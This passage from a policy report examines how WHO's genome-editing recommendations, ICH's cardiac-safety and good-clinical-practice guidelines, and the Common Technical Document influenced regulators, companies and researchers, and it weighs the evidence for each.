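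China's reforms came earlier too. *An ethical framework for human genomic enhancement in China* lists a Civil Code with new provisions on embryo research in January 2021, a criminal-law amendment covering unethical gene editing in March, and a Biosafety Law in April. The Director-General's statement was already public while Chinese lawmakers were working on these laws, but they would have known about the scandal in Shenzhen without WHO.

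WHO's guidance most plausibly had an effect in Russia. In 2019 the geneticist Denis Rebrikov said he planned to edit embryos to resist HIV, as He Jiankui had done, but for couples in which the woman carried the virus. When he found no willing participants, he suggested dwarfism, deafness or blindness as other targets. In October, three months after the Director-General's statement, Russia's health ministry called such work premature and said it would not approve his plans.

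The committee wrote that the Director-General's call "was heeded", and gave this as its example. The timing fits, but the committee was judging the result of its own advice. The ministry also had a 2012 decree restricting the use of embryos, and might well have refused without WHO. At most, WHO made an awkward refusal easier. A lack of volunteers and the ministry's power to refuse seem to have stopped Rebrikov, after neither the scientists' norm nor He's disgrace had deterred him.

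South Africa briefly moved the other way. Its research ethics council issued guidelines in 2024 that set out a regulated route for research on heritable editing and anticipated possible clinical use. The council revoked them in July 2025 after criticism from academics. Borham and colleagues attribute the reversal to weak consultation at home and do not mention any intervention by WHO.

The committee had asked WHO to start reviewing its recommendations within three years and finish within another 18 months, by January 2026 at the latest. Borham and colleagues found no published assessment by the end of 2025. They also note that registration is voluntary and that no independent body audits compliance worldwide.

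### Companies that want to edit embryos

In August 2025 the entrepreneur Cathy Tie told NPR (2025) about her company, Manhattan Project, the first to announce that it meant to work towards gene-edited babies. She said she wanted to do this "in the light, with transparency". Undark (2026) reported that the company, renamed Manhattan Genomics, shut down in March 2026 because of what Tie called "co-founder conflict".

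Tie started another, Origin Genomics, the same month. The company announced that it would work only in the United States, under the oversight of an independent ethics board. Laboratory research on cells and embryos can be legal there, and Stein (2026), in *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe*, found the company testing its technology on cells in New York. Federal restrictions apply to starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo. According to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Serial Entrepreneur and “Frankenstein’s” Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup*, Tie sees a way round them in state "Right to Try" laws, which give some gravely ill patients access to unapproved treatments. The Center campaigns against heritable editing, so its account isn't neutral. It is far from clear that a court would treat an embryo as such a patient.

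Business Standard (2025) reported that Preventive, a better-funded company based in San Francisco, had raised about $30 million and would not begin human trials until it had established safety. Its founder, Lucas Harrington, argues that correcting a few cells in an embryo is easier than repairing the damage in a sick adult (Center for Genetics and Society, *The start-ups dreaming of creating genetically modified babies*). A reporter told KQED that Preventive was exploring other jurisdictions for its research, possibly the United Arab Emirates, where she said embryo editing is legal. Undark names a third company with similar ambitions, Bootstrap Bio.

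These companies promise openness, ethics review and proof of safety, all of which the WHO committee wanted. But they would probably promise the same without the framework, because investors and prospective parents want reassurance too. Preventive's search for a jurisdiction is a harder test of the framework's influence. The committee said that avoiding responsible oversight does not justify doing research abroad. Preventive could answer that it would be going to a country that allows the work, not to one with no rules. The recommendation leaves room for that argument, and WHO has no authority to settle it.

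### Calls for a moratorium

In 2019 prominent scientists, including the CRISPR pioneers Feng Zhang and Emmanuelle Charpentier, called for a moratorium on heritable editing. In May 2025 the International Society for Cell and Gene Therapy (ISCT), the American Society of Gene and Cell Therapy and the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, whose members include biotechnology companies, called for a ten-year moratorium. ISCT (2025) cited the lack of safety evidence, the small number of cases in which anyone would need the technique, and the lack of ethical agreement. ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025) repeated the call that November in response to the new commercial ventures.

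WHO's committee had written that a moratorium works better with a fixed end date or clear conditions for lifting it, and the 2025 proposal has a fixed term. But the proposal has no legal force, as BioNews' *International call for moratorium on genome editing of the human germline* points out. Most of its supporters also give up little by backing it. Companies that treat patients with somatic editing mostly had no plans to edit embryos, and another scandal could damage their business. The selection problem that Downs and colleagues described for treaties applies here too.

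### Why nobody is known to have repeated it

Eight years after He's announcement, there is no confirmed case of anyone else using edited embryos to start a pregnancy. Those who credit the norm for this can cite a STAT article, reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society, which described researchers who secretly favour a more liberal approach but are mostly too timid to say so, no doubt with He's fate in mind. Their silence looks like the effect of a norm, but fear of criminal law may also explain it, because He was imprisoned as well as disgraced.

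National bans can't be the whole explanation, because a determined company could move to a country without a ban. Nobody is known to have succeeded in such a country. The company would still need skilled embryologists, many of whom work in countries where the procedure is illegal and want to keep their careers.

There has also been little reason to edit embryos. Most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can have their embryos tested and choose an unaffected one, which is cheaper and safer than editing. *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing* (Smith and Hunt, 2026) still lists the lack of medical need and unproven safety among its main objections. Avoiding something dangerous, rarely useful and widely illegal takes little restraint. Law and technical difficulty probably explain most of the restraint so far, with the scientists' norm reinforcing both and WHO strengthening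 that norm slightly.

The record may be incomplete. The world learned of He's experiment because he registered it and wanted recognition, but a clinic selling the procedure privately would have strong reasons to keep it secret.

The technical obstacle is shrinking. *New human embryo editing advances require tough conversations on ethical boundaries* (Knoepfler, 2026) discussed work at Columbia University on base editing in human embryos, a method that changes single letters of DNA without cutting through both strands, and called for a temporary moratorium because the science was moving so fast. The Irish Times' *Recent advances in human embryo gene editing raise more questions* (2026) reported that the newer technique may make engineered embryos possible. The American legal barrier could lapse, because Congress has to renew the clause every year. Some observers told NPR that the Trump administration's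 support for deregulation and fertility treatment could bring a change.

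## ICH: testing new drugs for dangerous heart rhythms

Regulators help write ICH's guidelines and then use them to judge the industry's products, whereas WHO's committee on genome editing could only hope that regulators would take its advice. Companies' responses to two ICH guidelines from 2005, on drugs that can disturb the heart's rhythm, are unusually well documented.

### How a guideline becomes a requirement

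*Update on ICH E14/S7B Cardiac Safety Regulations* (Lester, 2021) describes the five steps in making an ICH guideline. Experts from regulators and industry agree on a text, which ICH adopts as a draft. Each regulator then publishes the draft in its own jurisdiction and collects comments. These usually arrive through industry associations, according to ISPE, an association of pharmaceutical engineers. The experts revise the text, and ICH adopts a final version in the fourth step. This changes nothing for companies, because ICH only recommends the text to regulators. In the fifth step, each regulator puts the text into its own rules.

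The process takes years. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) put the latest revision of the heart-rhythm guidelines out for comment in August 2020. According to EMA's *ICH guideline E14/S7B* (2022), its committee approved the final text in January 2022 and it took effect that August. RAPS's *ICH adopts Q1 guideline on stability testing* (2026) reports a similar wait for a guideline on how long drugs keep. ICH issued the draft in April 2025 and the final version on 26 November 2026, so regulators are only now starting the fifth step.

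The FDA's edition of the heart-rhythm revision states that it "is not binding on FDA or the public" and that a company may take another approach if that approach satisfies the law. Yet according to *A Conceptual Translational Bench-to-Bedside Cardiac Safety Framework*, regulators require virtually all new drug candidates to undergo this kind of assessment. Both can be true because the law requires a company to show that its drug is safe, and the guideline sets out evidence that reviewers have already agreed to accept. The guideline therefore works as a condition of market access, which regulators enforce.

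### The withdrawn drugs

Pater (2005), in *Methodological considerations in the design of trials for safety assessment*, traces regulators' growing interest in the problem to the late 1980s, when doctors were reporting a dangerous heart rhythm, torsades de pointes, in patients who took the hay fever drug terfenadine. The cardiologists who checked heart traces during the drug's development had apparently measured them by eye or with calipers, and had missed the warning sign. Terfenadine eventually left the market. *25 Years of Cardiac Ion Channel QSAR* (Iwan, Grisoni and colleagues, 2026) reports that at least three other drugs left the market between 1997 and 2001: the antihistamine astemizole, the heartburn drug cisapride and the antibiotic grepafloxacin.

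The warning sign was a longer QT interval. In each heartbeat, an electrical signal makes the heart's main chambers contract, and their cells must reset before the next beat. The QT interval is the time on an electrocardiogram (ECG) from the start of that signal to the end of the reset, usually about 400 milliseconds (ms). It shortens as the heart speeds up, so researchers adjust it for heart rate and call the result QTc.

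Heart cells reset by letting potassium flow out, much of it through a pore called the hERG channel. A drug that blocks this pore delays the reset and lengthens the QT interval. Some cells may then fire again too early, which can set off torsades, a very fast rhythm in which the heart pumps little blood. According to Iwan and colleagues, such different drugs did the same harm because the hERG channel has a more open entrance than related channels, and many kinds of molecule stick to its lining.

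Torsades is too rare for ordinary drug trials to catch. If a drug caused it in one patient in 50,000, a company that tested the drug on 3,000 people would expect to see 0.06 cases. The guidelines therefore have companies look for QT prolongation instead.

### What companies have to measure

ICH adopted both guidelines on 12 May 2005. The first, ICH's *The Non-Clinical Evaluation of the Potential for Delayed Ventricular Repolarization* (2005), known as S7B, covers laboratory and animal studies. ICH had released a draft in February 2002 and had to issue a new one in June 2004. Under S7B, a company tests whether its compound blocks the hERG channel and measures the QT interval in living animals, such as dogs or monkeys.

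ICH's *The Clinical Evaluation of QT/QTc Interval Prolongation and Proarrhythmic Potential* (2005), known as E14, covers tests in people. It introduced the "thorough QT" study, in which healthy volunteers take the new drug, a placebo, or moxifloxacin, an antibiotic that slightly lengthens the QT interval. The dose of the new drug has to be high enough to match the drug levels expected in the most exposed patients, such as those whose kidneys clear it slowly. Moxifloxacin is included because if the researchers can't detect its known effect, they could have missed an effect of the new drug too.

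The researchers subtract the volunteers' starting QTc and the change on placebo, which leaves the average effect of the drug. Because this estimate is uncertain, E14 applies its limit to the upper bound of a one-sided 95% confidence interval, which must lie below 10 ms. In a reasonably large study,

upper bound = mean effect + 1.645 × standard error.

Suppose a drug lengthens the interval by 6 ms on average. With a standard error of 1.5 ms, the bound is 6 + 2.5 = 8.5 ms and the drug passes. With a standard error of 3 ms, the bound is 6 + 4.9 = 10.9 ms and it fails, although the estimated effect is the same. Halving the standard error takes about four times as many volunteers. A company therefore can't pass the test by running a study too small to detect an effect.

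A drug that fails the test isn't banned. Three FDA scientists explain in *FDA's insights* (Ji, Johannesen and Garnett, 2025) that regulators do not regard a 10 ms increase in healthy people as dangerous in itself. The increase could become dangerous in a heart patient with an unusually high level of the drug in the blood, so the company normally has to monitor patients' hearts more closely in later trials. Some companies give up on the drug instead.

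In terms of the two payoff tables, the companies faced a restraint problem. The study costs money and may reveal a fault in a valuable product, so a company that skipped it would gain on its rivals. The regulators mostly faced a coordination problem, because they all wanted much the same evidence and none had much to gain from insisting on a slightly different study. ICH could settle which study to require, and the regulators could then impose it on companies by refusing to approve drugs without it.

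### How companies responded

Ji and colleagues report that no drug has left the US market because of torsades since the FDA implemented the guidelines. Their source is a 2013 article, but Iwan and colleagues likewise report that no new drug was withdrawn for delaying the heart's reset through at least 2021. Withdrawals fell from four in about five years to none in sixteen, which is a striking change. The count is a crude measure of the guidelines' effect, though, because a regulator may leave a risky drug on the market with a warning, and the scandals had already made companies wary before 2005.

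Companies also drop many risky compounds long before testing them in people. Ji and colleagues note that the industry has become better at avoiding molecules that block hERG. The first computer models that predict hERG block from a molecule's structure appeared as early as 2002, the year of the first S7B draft. EFPIA, which represents drug companies in Europe, told regulators in its *Submission of comments on ICH guideline E14/S7B* (2020) that letting laboratory and animal results inform the human heart tests had been standard practice for two decades. If so, companies were doing it around 2000. They may have been anticipating a guideline that their own experts were helping to write, or reacting to the withdrawals.

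Research on other heart channels gives a hint of how much the guidelines mattered. Blocking a second channel can cancel out the effect of blocking hERG, so in 2013 regulators, companies and academics launched a voluntary initiative to test drugs on several channels. Iwan and colleagues surveyed 155 modelling studies published between 2001 and mid-2026 and found that 137 covered hERG alone, although enough public data had existed for years to model two other important channels. Iwan and colleagues attribute this partly to the lack of a requirement and partly to habit and patchy data. But they also cite industry surveys in which companies increasingly test compounds on several channels in the laboratory without being required to.

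The best evidence comes from what happened when ICH relaxed E14. Under the original analysis, researchers compared the drug with placebo at each time point after the dose, and every comparison had to pass, so one noisy set of readings could sink a drug. In December 2015 ICH accepted a different main analysis, which fits a single line to all the readings:

QTc effect = *a* + *b* × concentration of the drug in the blood.

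The company then checks the upper bound at the highest concentration it expects in patients. Lester recounts that a pilot study had shown that this method worked with small groups. Companies could therefore use ECGs from their first trials in people, which they run anyway, and could leave out moxifloxacin if those trials reached twice the highest expected concentration.

Ji and colleagues examined 424 reports of QT studies that the FDA reviewed between January 2016 and July 2024. Thorough QT studies fell from 75% of the reports in 2016 to 47% in 2017 and 41% in 2023. The early-trial substitute's share rose from 6% in 2016 to 39% in 2023. Most of the other reports concerned cancer drugs, which are often too toxic to give to healthy volunteers.

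However, the number of thorough QT studies stayed roughly stable. Their share fell because companies submitted more reports and used other methods for most of the extra ones. If the number had been exactly constant, a fall from 75% to 41% would mean that the total had grown by more than 80%. Still, the shift suggests that companies had previously run thorough QT studies because regulators expected them to. If companies had been running them for their own reasons, they would have had little cause to choose other methods once regulators allowed it.

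The refusals support the same conclusion, because the companies that were refused ran a study they had tried to avoid. Companies ran 134 of the thorough QT studies in 2016 or later. In 38 of these cases the company had asked to use the substitute, and the FDA had refused 36 times, most often because the early trials had not reached a high enough concentration of the drug. In the other 96 cases the company never asked, perhaps because it knew that it would not qualify. These figures do not give a refusal rate, because a company whose request succeeded would seldom go on to run a thorough QT study.

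The new analysis also made thorough QT studies smaller. Those that used it had 35% to 67% fewer volunteers at the median, depending on the design. In 2022 regulators relaxed the requirements again, which helped the makers of the Covid-19 treatment Paxlovid, among others. They had tested its main ingredient in only ten healthy volunteers, at 1.5 times the highest expected concentration. The FDA let them make up the shortfall with a clean hERG test and a clean monkey study.

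Reviewers still have to watch for drugs that do not fit the simple linear model. Macimorelin lengthened the QT interval some time after its concentration in the blood had risen, and FDA reviewers found a similar delay at three different doses. A model based only on the single high dose in the thorough QT study might have understated the effect of lower doses.

Practice is looser among doctors, whom no regulator checks in this way. *QT Assessment in Early Drug Development* describes a British study of prescribing in which 22 patients already had a very long QT interval, above 500 ms. Only two of them had been identified before they received their medicine. The comparison is rough, because doctors are busy and E14 is not addressed to them, but it suggests that publishing the science alone would not have made companies test nearly every new drug.

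### The cost in abandoned drugs

The tests are good at catching dangerous drugs but also flag many safe ones. To use invented numbers, suppose that 50 of 1,000 candidate compounds would cause torsades, and that a test flags all 50 along with 20% of the 950 safe ones. Of the 240 compounds flagged, 190 (79%) would be safe.

Verapamil, an old heart drug, strongly blocks hERG but does not cause torsades, because it also blocks a calcium channel. A company that found a similar compound today might well drop it. According to *The Challenges of Predicting Drug-Induced QTc Prolongation in Humans*, companies are likely to stop developing a drug if any laboratory or animal test suggests a torsades risk, regardless of how well the test has been validated. Regulators are only partly responsible for this, because a company with a hundred candidates may find it cheaper to discard one than to prove it safe.

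Nobody knows how many useful drugs patients have lost. Iwan and colleagues cite one early estimate that companies abandoned up to 60% of new compounds that tested positive for hERG block, but they know of no formal study of how many would have been safe. Lester, who works for a contract research company, also thinks companies have probably given up on beneficial drugs too soon. Regulators can count deaths from a drug on the market, but they can't count the patients who went without a drug because its developer abandoned it. That may be why ICH took ten years to make the thorough QT study easier to avoid.

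### What regulators would have done without ICH

Regulators would almost certainly have demanded some kind of QT testing without ICH. They had been worried about terfenadine for over a decade, and in December 1997 the EU's drug committee issued its own advice on assessing QT prolongation in non-cardiovascular drugs. The FDA had approved terfenadine and had good reason to avoid approving another drug with the same risk. ICH may even have delayed testing requirements a little, since more than three years passed between the first draft of S7B and the final version.

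The FDA also did work that ICH could not have done. In 2006 it set up a team of specialists to review QT studies, and the team soon saw that the concentration of a drug in the blood was a better guide to its effect on the QT interval than the time since the dose. ICH added this to E14 in 2015.

Most of the safety gain therefore probably belongs to the regulators and to better science. ICH contributed a single study design with a single threshold, which a company could use in the United States, Europe and Japan. Without it, each regulator might have chosen its own dose, comparison drug and limit, and companies might have had to repeat the study for each market. Smaller regulators could also adopt a finished text that they might have struggled to write themselves. TGA's *ICH topic S 7B*, for example, is little more than a notice that Australia's drug regulator has adopted the guideline. No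 group of rich countries ignored ICH and could serve as a comparison, so the size of its contribution is a matter of judgement.

### A common format for applications

The Common Technical Document is ICH's standard layout for the file that a company submits when it applies to sell a drug. Before it existed, a company had to rearrange the same data for each regulator. Now the summaries and the reports on manufacturing quality, animal studies and human trials are in the same order everywhere, and only an administrative part at the front differs from country to country.

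The format doesn't require any company to give up a profitable product or run an extra experiment. Each regulator that adopts it saves companies work and makes it easier for its own reviewers to compare notes with colleagues abroad. Once the big markets use it, a company that invented its own layout would only make trouble for itself. These incentives match the coordination table almost exactly, apart from the one-off cost of switching.

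### Adoption beyond the founders

ICH sorts its guidelines into three tiers by importance. The top tier contains the three required for admission. The second contains five, including the Common Technical Document and several on reporting side effects. Eglovitch reports that in ICH's surveys of its newer members and some observers, implementation of these five rose from 47% in 2019 to 64% in 2021 and 73% in 2024. Implementation of the third tier, the remaining guidelines, rose from 70% in 2021 to 79% in 2024, mainly because of Brazil, China and Türkiye. The regulators reported their own progress, though companies mostly agreed with them about the second tier.

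Membership seems to be an incentive to adopt ICH guidelines. ICH can't compel a regulator to adopt them, but it can exclude one from the group that writes new guidelines. In the 2024 survey, the Nigerian and South African regulators, then observers, had implemented the top-tier guidelines on stability testing and clinical practice. SBE News (2025) reported that ICH admitted both as members in November 2025.

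Adoption should make it easier for companies to apply in more countries. *Harmonizing health* (Dangy-Caye, Mousset and colleagues, 2025) tested this with data from 14 multinational drug companies on ten markets, seven of them in Asia. It compared the median delay between a new drug's first approval anywhere and the company's application in a given country, before that country became involved with ICH as a member or observer and in 2022. The delay shrank by 622 days in China, 289 in Brazil and 279 in Indonesia, but by only about 70 days in Taiwan and Saudi Arabia. In some markets it grew, by 63% in South Korea and generally by 15% or less in the others.

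The researchers work for the drug company Sanofi and for the Centre for Innovation in Regulatory Science, which also ran ICH's 2024 survey, and the industry has an interest in harmonised rules. But they are fairly open about the weakness of their evidence. When China joined ICH in 2017, it was also starting to accept foreign trial data and speeding up its reviews, and either reform could have brought applications forward without ICH. A government that wants new drugs sooner may join ICH and overhaul its drug agency at the same time. Companies also choose where to apply first, and China's market would have attracted them anyway. The study has no comparison group of countries that stayed outside ICH, which might have shown whether delays were shrinking everywhere.

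Dangy-Caye and colleagues add that regulators sometimes interpret the same guideline differently, so requirements again vary by country. A survey that counts adopted guidelines would not show this, because each regulator would count as having implemented the text.

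## ICH: the good clinical practice guideline

The heart-rhythm guidelines cover what a company should measure, while E6, ICH's guideline on good clinical practice, covers how to run a trial and how to prove afterwards that it was run properly. E6 left much to the judgement of the people in charge. Many companies nonetheless made the opposite mistake to paper adoption and did far more than E6 required, as did universities running trials that ICH had not written it for.

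### What E6 asks for

ICH adopted E6 in May 1996. Its main ethical requirements come from the Declaration of Helsinki, the medical profession's statement of principles for research on people. Patients must freely agree to take part after someone has explained the trial to them, and an independent ethics committee must approve the trial's written plan before it starts. The expected benefits must justify the risks, and the safety of participants comes before the interests of science.

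Much of the rest of the guideline concerns proof that all this happened. The sponsor, meaning the company or institution responsible for the trial, has to keep many "essential documents" and appoint monitors to check on the hospitals taking part. Monitors confirm that patients were eligible and consented before they joined, that the hospital stored the drug correctly, and that doctors reported side effects on time. They also check the data the hospital sends to the sponsor against patients' medical records, which is called source data verification.

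The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline for good clinical practice E6(R2)* (2016) prints the 1996 text with later additions marked. The 1996 text told sponsors to base the amount of monitoring on a trial's purpose, size and complexity. It said that monitors generally needed to visit the hospitals, and reserved remote monitoring for "exceptional circumstances". But it did not tell monitors to check every entry, and it said that checking a statistical sample might be acceptable.

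ICH wrote E6 for trials whose results a company plans to submit to regulators. For other research on people, E6 says only that its principles "may also be applied".

### How it reached other research

European law brought E6 into academic drug trials. A directive that EU countries had adopted by May 2004 required good clinical practice in drug trials generally, and a second, in 2005, said that researchers should take E6 "into account". *The Unintended Consequences of Clinical Trials Regulations* (McMahon, Conway and colleagues, 2009) reported that the helpline of the MHRA, Britain's drug regulator, said some EU countries had made E6 their legal standard but the UK had not. British researchers were legally bound only to use qualified staff, follow quality procedures, keep accurate data, protect confidentiality and document consent, but auditors still held trial centres "aggressively" to the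 whole guideline.

Other fields adopted E6 with even less legal reason. Buccheri, James and colleagues (2025), in *Large simple randomized controlled trials*, note that people came to treat it as relevant to trials of medical devices. For *Stakeholders' views on the most and least helpful aspects*, Dombeck, Swezey and colleagues (2022) interviewed 23 regular users of the guideline in 2019. One, at a Belgian university, had seen an ethics committee cite it for studies of social behaviour. Another, at a Canadian university, said that reviewers applied it to studies unrelated to drug approval and expected researchers to "dot some i's and cross t's" where this made no sense.

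### Why sponsors read it so strictly

A sponsor cannot be sure in advance how an inspector will judge a plan to check only a sample of entries. Suppose, for illustration, that checking every entry costs $5 million more than checking a sample, and that the sponsor would lose $500 million if a regulator rejected the trial. Full checking then saves money on average if it lowers the chance of rejection by more than one percentage point. Even a small risk that an inspector will object to sampling can therefore justify checking every entry.

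Companies often hire contract research firms to run their trials. These firms have even less reason to economise, because the client pays for the extra visits and may drop them if a trial fails an inspection. Buccheri and colleagues suspect that the firms' vested interests help to keep trials complicated. A university has no drug sales to protect, but its auditors may use the same checklist, and it may find doing the paperwork easier than arguing.

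This explanation fits what practitioners say. Tudur Smith, Stocken and colleagues (2012) wrote in *The Value of Source Data Verification in a Cancer Clinical Trial* that people frequently misinterpreted the guideline and made site visits routine. According to Hamidi, Eisenstein and colleagues (2024) in *Source Data Verification (SDV) quality in clinical research*, pressure also came from the US National Institutes of Health, which tightened its own monitoring rules after a fraud in a network of breast and bowel cancer trials.

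### What the checking costs

Monitoring is usually estimated to take 25 to 40% of a trial's cost, the range given by Le Marsney, Williams and colleagues (2022) in *Research monitoring practices in critical care research*. Hamidi and colleagues give the same range for source data verification alone. The two estimates can hardly both be right, because Hamidi and colleagues also report that verification takes up 46% of monitors' time on site. If verification makes up a similar share of monitoring costs, it would account for roughly 12 to 18% of a trial's budget.

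Some older figures are narrower. Tudur Smith and colleagues cite one study that put on-site monitoring at about 25 to 30% of the cost of large cardiovascular trials, and a 2005 survey in which Swedish drug companies attributed half of their spending on good clinical practice in late-stage trials to verification. In *Barriers to the conduct of randomised clinical trials within all disease areas*, Djurisic, Rath and colleagues (2017) say that monitoring can add 30 to 40% or more to the cost of certain trials. An increase of 30 to 40% would make monitoring 23 to 29% of the total. A quarter of the budget is therefore a reasonable guess for a large company trial, but the evidence for the upper end of the range looks weak.

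These figures should not be applied to academic trials without more evidence. *Generating evidence on a risk-based monitoring approach in the academic setting* counted the hours that one university unit spent monitoring 33 projects. By then, the unit no longer checked everything, and monitoring cost about $399,000 in staff time, or $12,000 per project and $166 for each problem found.

### What the checking finds

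Tudur Smith and colleagues had an unusual chance to test whether full verification matters. A British trial had compared two treatments in 533 patients with advanced cancer, using mostly central checks on the data. Towards the end, its managers sent monitors to verify all the important entries for every patient. The researchers could then compare the trial's results before and after this verification. In the table, ratios above 1 favour the new treatment, and the brackets give 95% confidence intervals.

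| Result | Before verification | After verification |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths recorded | 469 | 498 |
| Overall survival (hazard ratio) | 1.18 (0.99–1.42) | 1.18 (0.99–1.41) |
| Survival without the cancer getting worse (hazard ratio) | 1.29 (1.08–1.54) | 1.30 (1.09–1.54) |
| Tumour shrinkage (odds ratio) | 2.45 (1.49–4.04) | 1.67 (1.04–2.68) |

The monitors found 29 deaths that were missing from the database, but these were spread evenly between the two groups, so the comparison hardly changed. *Statistical Considerations for Trials in Adjuvant Treatment of Colorectal Cancer* makes the general point that random errors do almost nothing to bias a large randomised trial. The result for tumour shrinkage changed much more, mostly because the two databases contained different scans. Tudur Smith and colleagues thought that a system for tracking missing scans and an independent panel to read them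 could fix this more efficiently. The monitors also overlooked four ineligible patients whom the original checks had caught.

This was one trial, and its main outcome, death, is harder to record wrongly than most outcomes. But monitoring visits can miss even gross fraud. In a European stroke trial, one site invented data on 438 patients. Monitors who visited the site noticed nothing, and central statistical checks later exposed the fraud.

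Hamidi and colleagues searched the literature up to October 2022 and found no study that measured what proportion of errors verification catches. Companies had spent heavily on verification for decades, though its accuracy was unknown. The European Medicines Agency nevertheless asked for evidence that lighter methods are no worse than the traditional ones, although the traditional methods had never had to meet a similar requirement.

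### The academics' complaint

McMahon and colleagues argued that the rules were seriously damaging non-commercial research. Europe's largest independent cancer research network started 38 new trials in 2001, 19 in 2004 and seven in 2005, while its costs rose by 85%. By one estimate, the non-commercial share of European trials fell from 40% to 14% by the end of 2005. McMahon and colleagues attributed this to "regulatory creep", in which people treat advice as if it were law, and urged academics to do only what the law required.

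The alarming falls are poor evidence about E6. Most of the reports that McMahon and colleagues cite blame the 2001 directive, a binding law that also required authorisation from national regulators and made universities reluctant to act as sponsors. The cancer network's decline may have begun before the directive took effect, and there is no comparison with countries that had E6 without the directive. The complaint about audits is stronger because auditors demanded things that the regulator said were not legally required.

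Simple trials also remained possible under E6. Buccheri and colleagues describe RECOVERY, a mainly British trial of Covid-19 treatments that enrolled more than 48,000 patients by April 2023. Hospital staff trained themselves in 20 minutes and filled in a one-page form, and national health records supplied much of the remaining data, so nobody needed to verify entries at the bedside. Few sponsors have access to such records, and a company testing a little-known drug would need to collect far more data on side effects.

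Djurisic and colleagues add that regulators and industry settled the monitoring duties without consulting enough academic experts in trial methods. Academics could object when the FDA published the draft for comment in the Federal Register as *Guideline for Good Clinical Practice* (1995). But commenting on a finished draft gives less influence than helping to write it, and academics had no seat of their own in ICH.

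Before the latest revision of E6, the Clinical Trials Transformation Initiative, a partnership between Duke University and the FDA, surveyed 327 people in 39 countries who worked with the guideline. *Informing the Renovations to the ICH E6 GCP Guideline* (2020) reports that monitoring was the topic respondents most often wanted revised (45%), followed closely by the lists of essential documents. The ethical principles were much less controversial. For example, 78% saw no need to change the rule that participants' rights and safety come first. The respondents were volunteers, mostly from Europe and North America, so the percentages are only a rough guide to opinion.

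### What E6 did for patients and companies

Djurisic and colleagues are right that no empirical evidence supports the wide adoption of E6, but some of its requirements, such as that doctors ask for consent, hardly need any. It is harder to tell what E6 added, because ICH based it on existing rules in Europe, Japan, the United States and several other places, where patients already had much of this protection.

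E6 probably made more difference in countries with weaker rules. One of Dombeck and colleagues' interviewees, who handled regulatory affairs at a British contract firm, described working in countries where the official requirements were "quite sketchy, at best". The firm followed E6 anyway, including its list of what a consent form must contain, because clients wanted to use the data to sell drugs in the EU. The conditions for selling in a rich market therefore gave patients protections that local law did not.

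The same arrangement lets a company run one trial in many countries and submit the results to each regulator. Interviewees valued this highly, though all of them worked on trials meant for drug approval, the kind E6 suits best. One of them still complained that people focus so much on the documents that they forget "the real protection".

### Two revisions

In 2013 the FDA encouraged companies to match monitoring to risk, and ICH followed in November 2016 with an addendum to E6. ICH asked sponsors to take a "systematic, prioritized, risk-based approach" and let them monitor entirely remotely where they could justify it. It inserted the new paragraphs beside the old ones and noted that the new text prevailed in any conflict. Cautious sponsors could still read, a few lines above the new text, that trials generally need site visits.

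In November 2019, ICH approved a plan to rewrite the guideline in full. This time it met academics during the drafting, published draft principles in 2021 and received more than 7,000 comments, according to a January 2025 presentation by ICH. It adopted the main text that month. The European Medicines Agency's *ICH E6(R3) Guideline for Good Clinical Practice* (2026) includes a principle that procedures should be proportionate to the risks and spare participants and investigators unnecessary burden. Monitors may check samples of the data and should concentrate on the most important parts. Detailed advice is now in annexes, and sponsors may depart from it if they can justify doing so.

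Regulators have adopted the new version fairly quickly. It took effect in the EU in July 2025. The European Medicines Agency's *ICH E6 Good clinical practice* gives January 2027 as the start date for a second annex, which covers newer kinds of trial. The FDA issued the new version as final guidance in September 2025 (Galio, 2026, *ICH E6(R3) Unpacked*), and Health Canada (2025) set a start date of 1 April 2026.

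Britain went further and made the principles law on 28 April 2026, for academic drug trials as well as commercial ones. The MHRA's *Clinical trials for medicines* explains that the law refers to the principles "as amended from time to time", so a future revision by ICH can change what British law requires. Academics may set aside parts of the annexes in trials that are not meant to support a licence, but they must document a "robust rationale". The MHRA says it does not want a line-by-line assessment and that its inspectors will be pragmatic. Still, a sponsor has to defend departing from the annexes, but probably not following them to the letter. An inspector could in theory now criticise a sponsor for checking too much, though it is hard to imagine one rejecting a trial for it.

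### Whether practice has loosened

Monitoring practice has loosened somewhat, but slowly and unevenly. Hamidi and colleagues report that before the pandemic, industry's adoption of reduced verification was only 20%, and of centralised monitoring 16%. Surveys cited by Le Marsney and colleagues found that every British trials unit based its monitoring of drug trials on a risk assessment, but only 21% of respondents in Ireland had ever done so. In their own survey of intensive-care researchers in Australia and New Zealand, 33 of the 56 who wrote monitoring plans used a risk assessment. Covid-19 brought about some of the change that the addendum had not. Of the 45 respondents whose monitoring the pandemic affected, 29 cut back on visits.

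IntuitionLabs' *ICH E6(R3) Risk-Based Monitoring Requirements* cites a 2024 Tufts University survey in which an average of 57% of trials used some component of risk-based quality management. IntuitionLabs is a vendor, and a trial can use a component without checking less.

A recent plan for a trial of a psychosomatic treatment for pain, *The effect of an adjunct psychosomatic intervention on perceived pain*, shows both the spread of E6 and its loosening. The trial involves no drug, yet the researchers hired a contract firm whose monitors are qualified in E6. The monitors will verify all entries on consent, eligibility, side effects and the main outcomes, but only 20% of the rest. They will also visit five times during recruitment, although the researchers class the trial as low-risk.

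Advice to companies still emphasizes inspections. The law firm Sidley Austin tells clients in *US FDA's Adoption of ICH E6(R3) Good Clinical Practice* (2025) that the new version "demands significant investment in compliance systems". *Proportionate Oversight, Provable Data*, in the trade publication Clinical Leader, asks whether companies' practices can withstand an inspector's toughest questions in 2027.

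### Why the correction took so long

ICH took 20 years to make its first correction to E6 and almost 29 to replace the text. Academics had been warning about the problem since before the EU directive took effect in 2004, so the first correction came at least twelve years after the problem was public. The replacement took more than five years from plan to adoption.

Drafting accounted for only part of the delay, because the 1996 text already allowed sampling. The problem was mostly how people applied it, and by the time ICH clarified the wording, companies had built their procedures, contracts and staff training around the strict reading. A sponsor that relaxed its checks alone bore the whole risk of an inspector's disapproval, so each had reason to wait until regulators had shown what they would accept. Companies could at least use their seats at ICH to press for a change, but the academics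 least able to take on the extra work had no seats there.

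## Codex Alimentarius: food standards before and after the WTO

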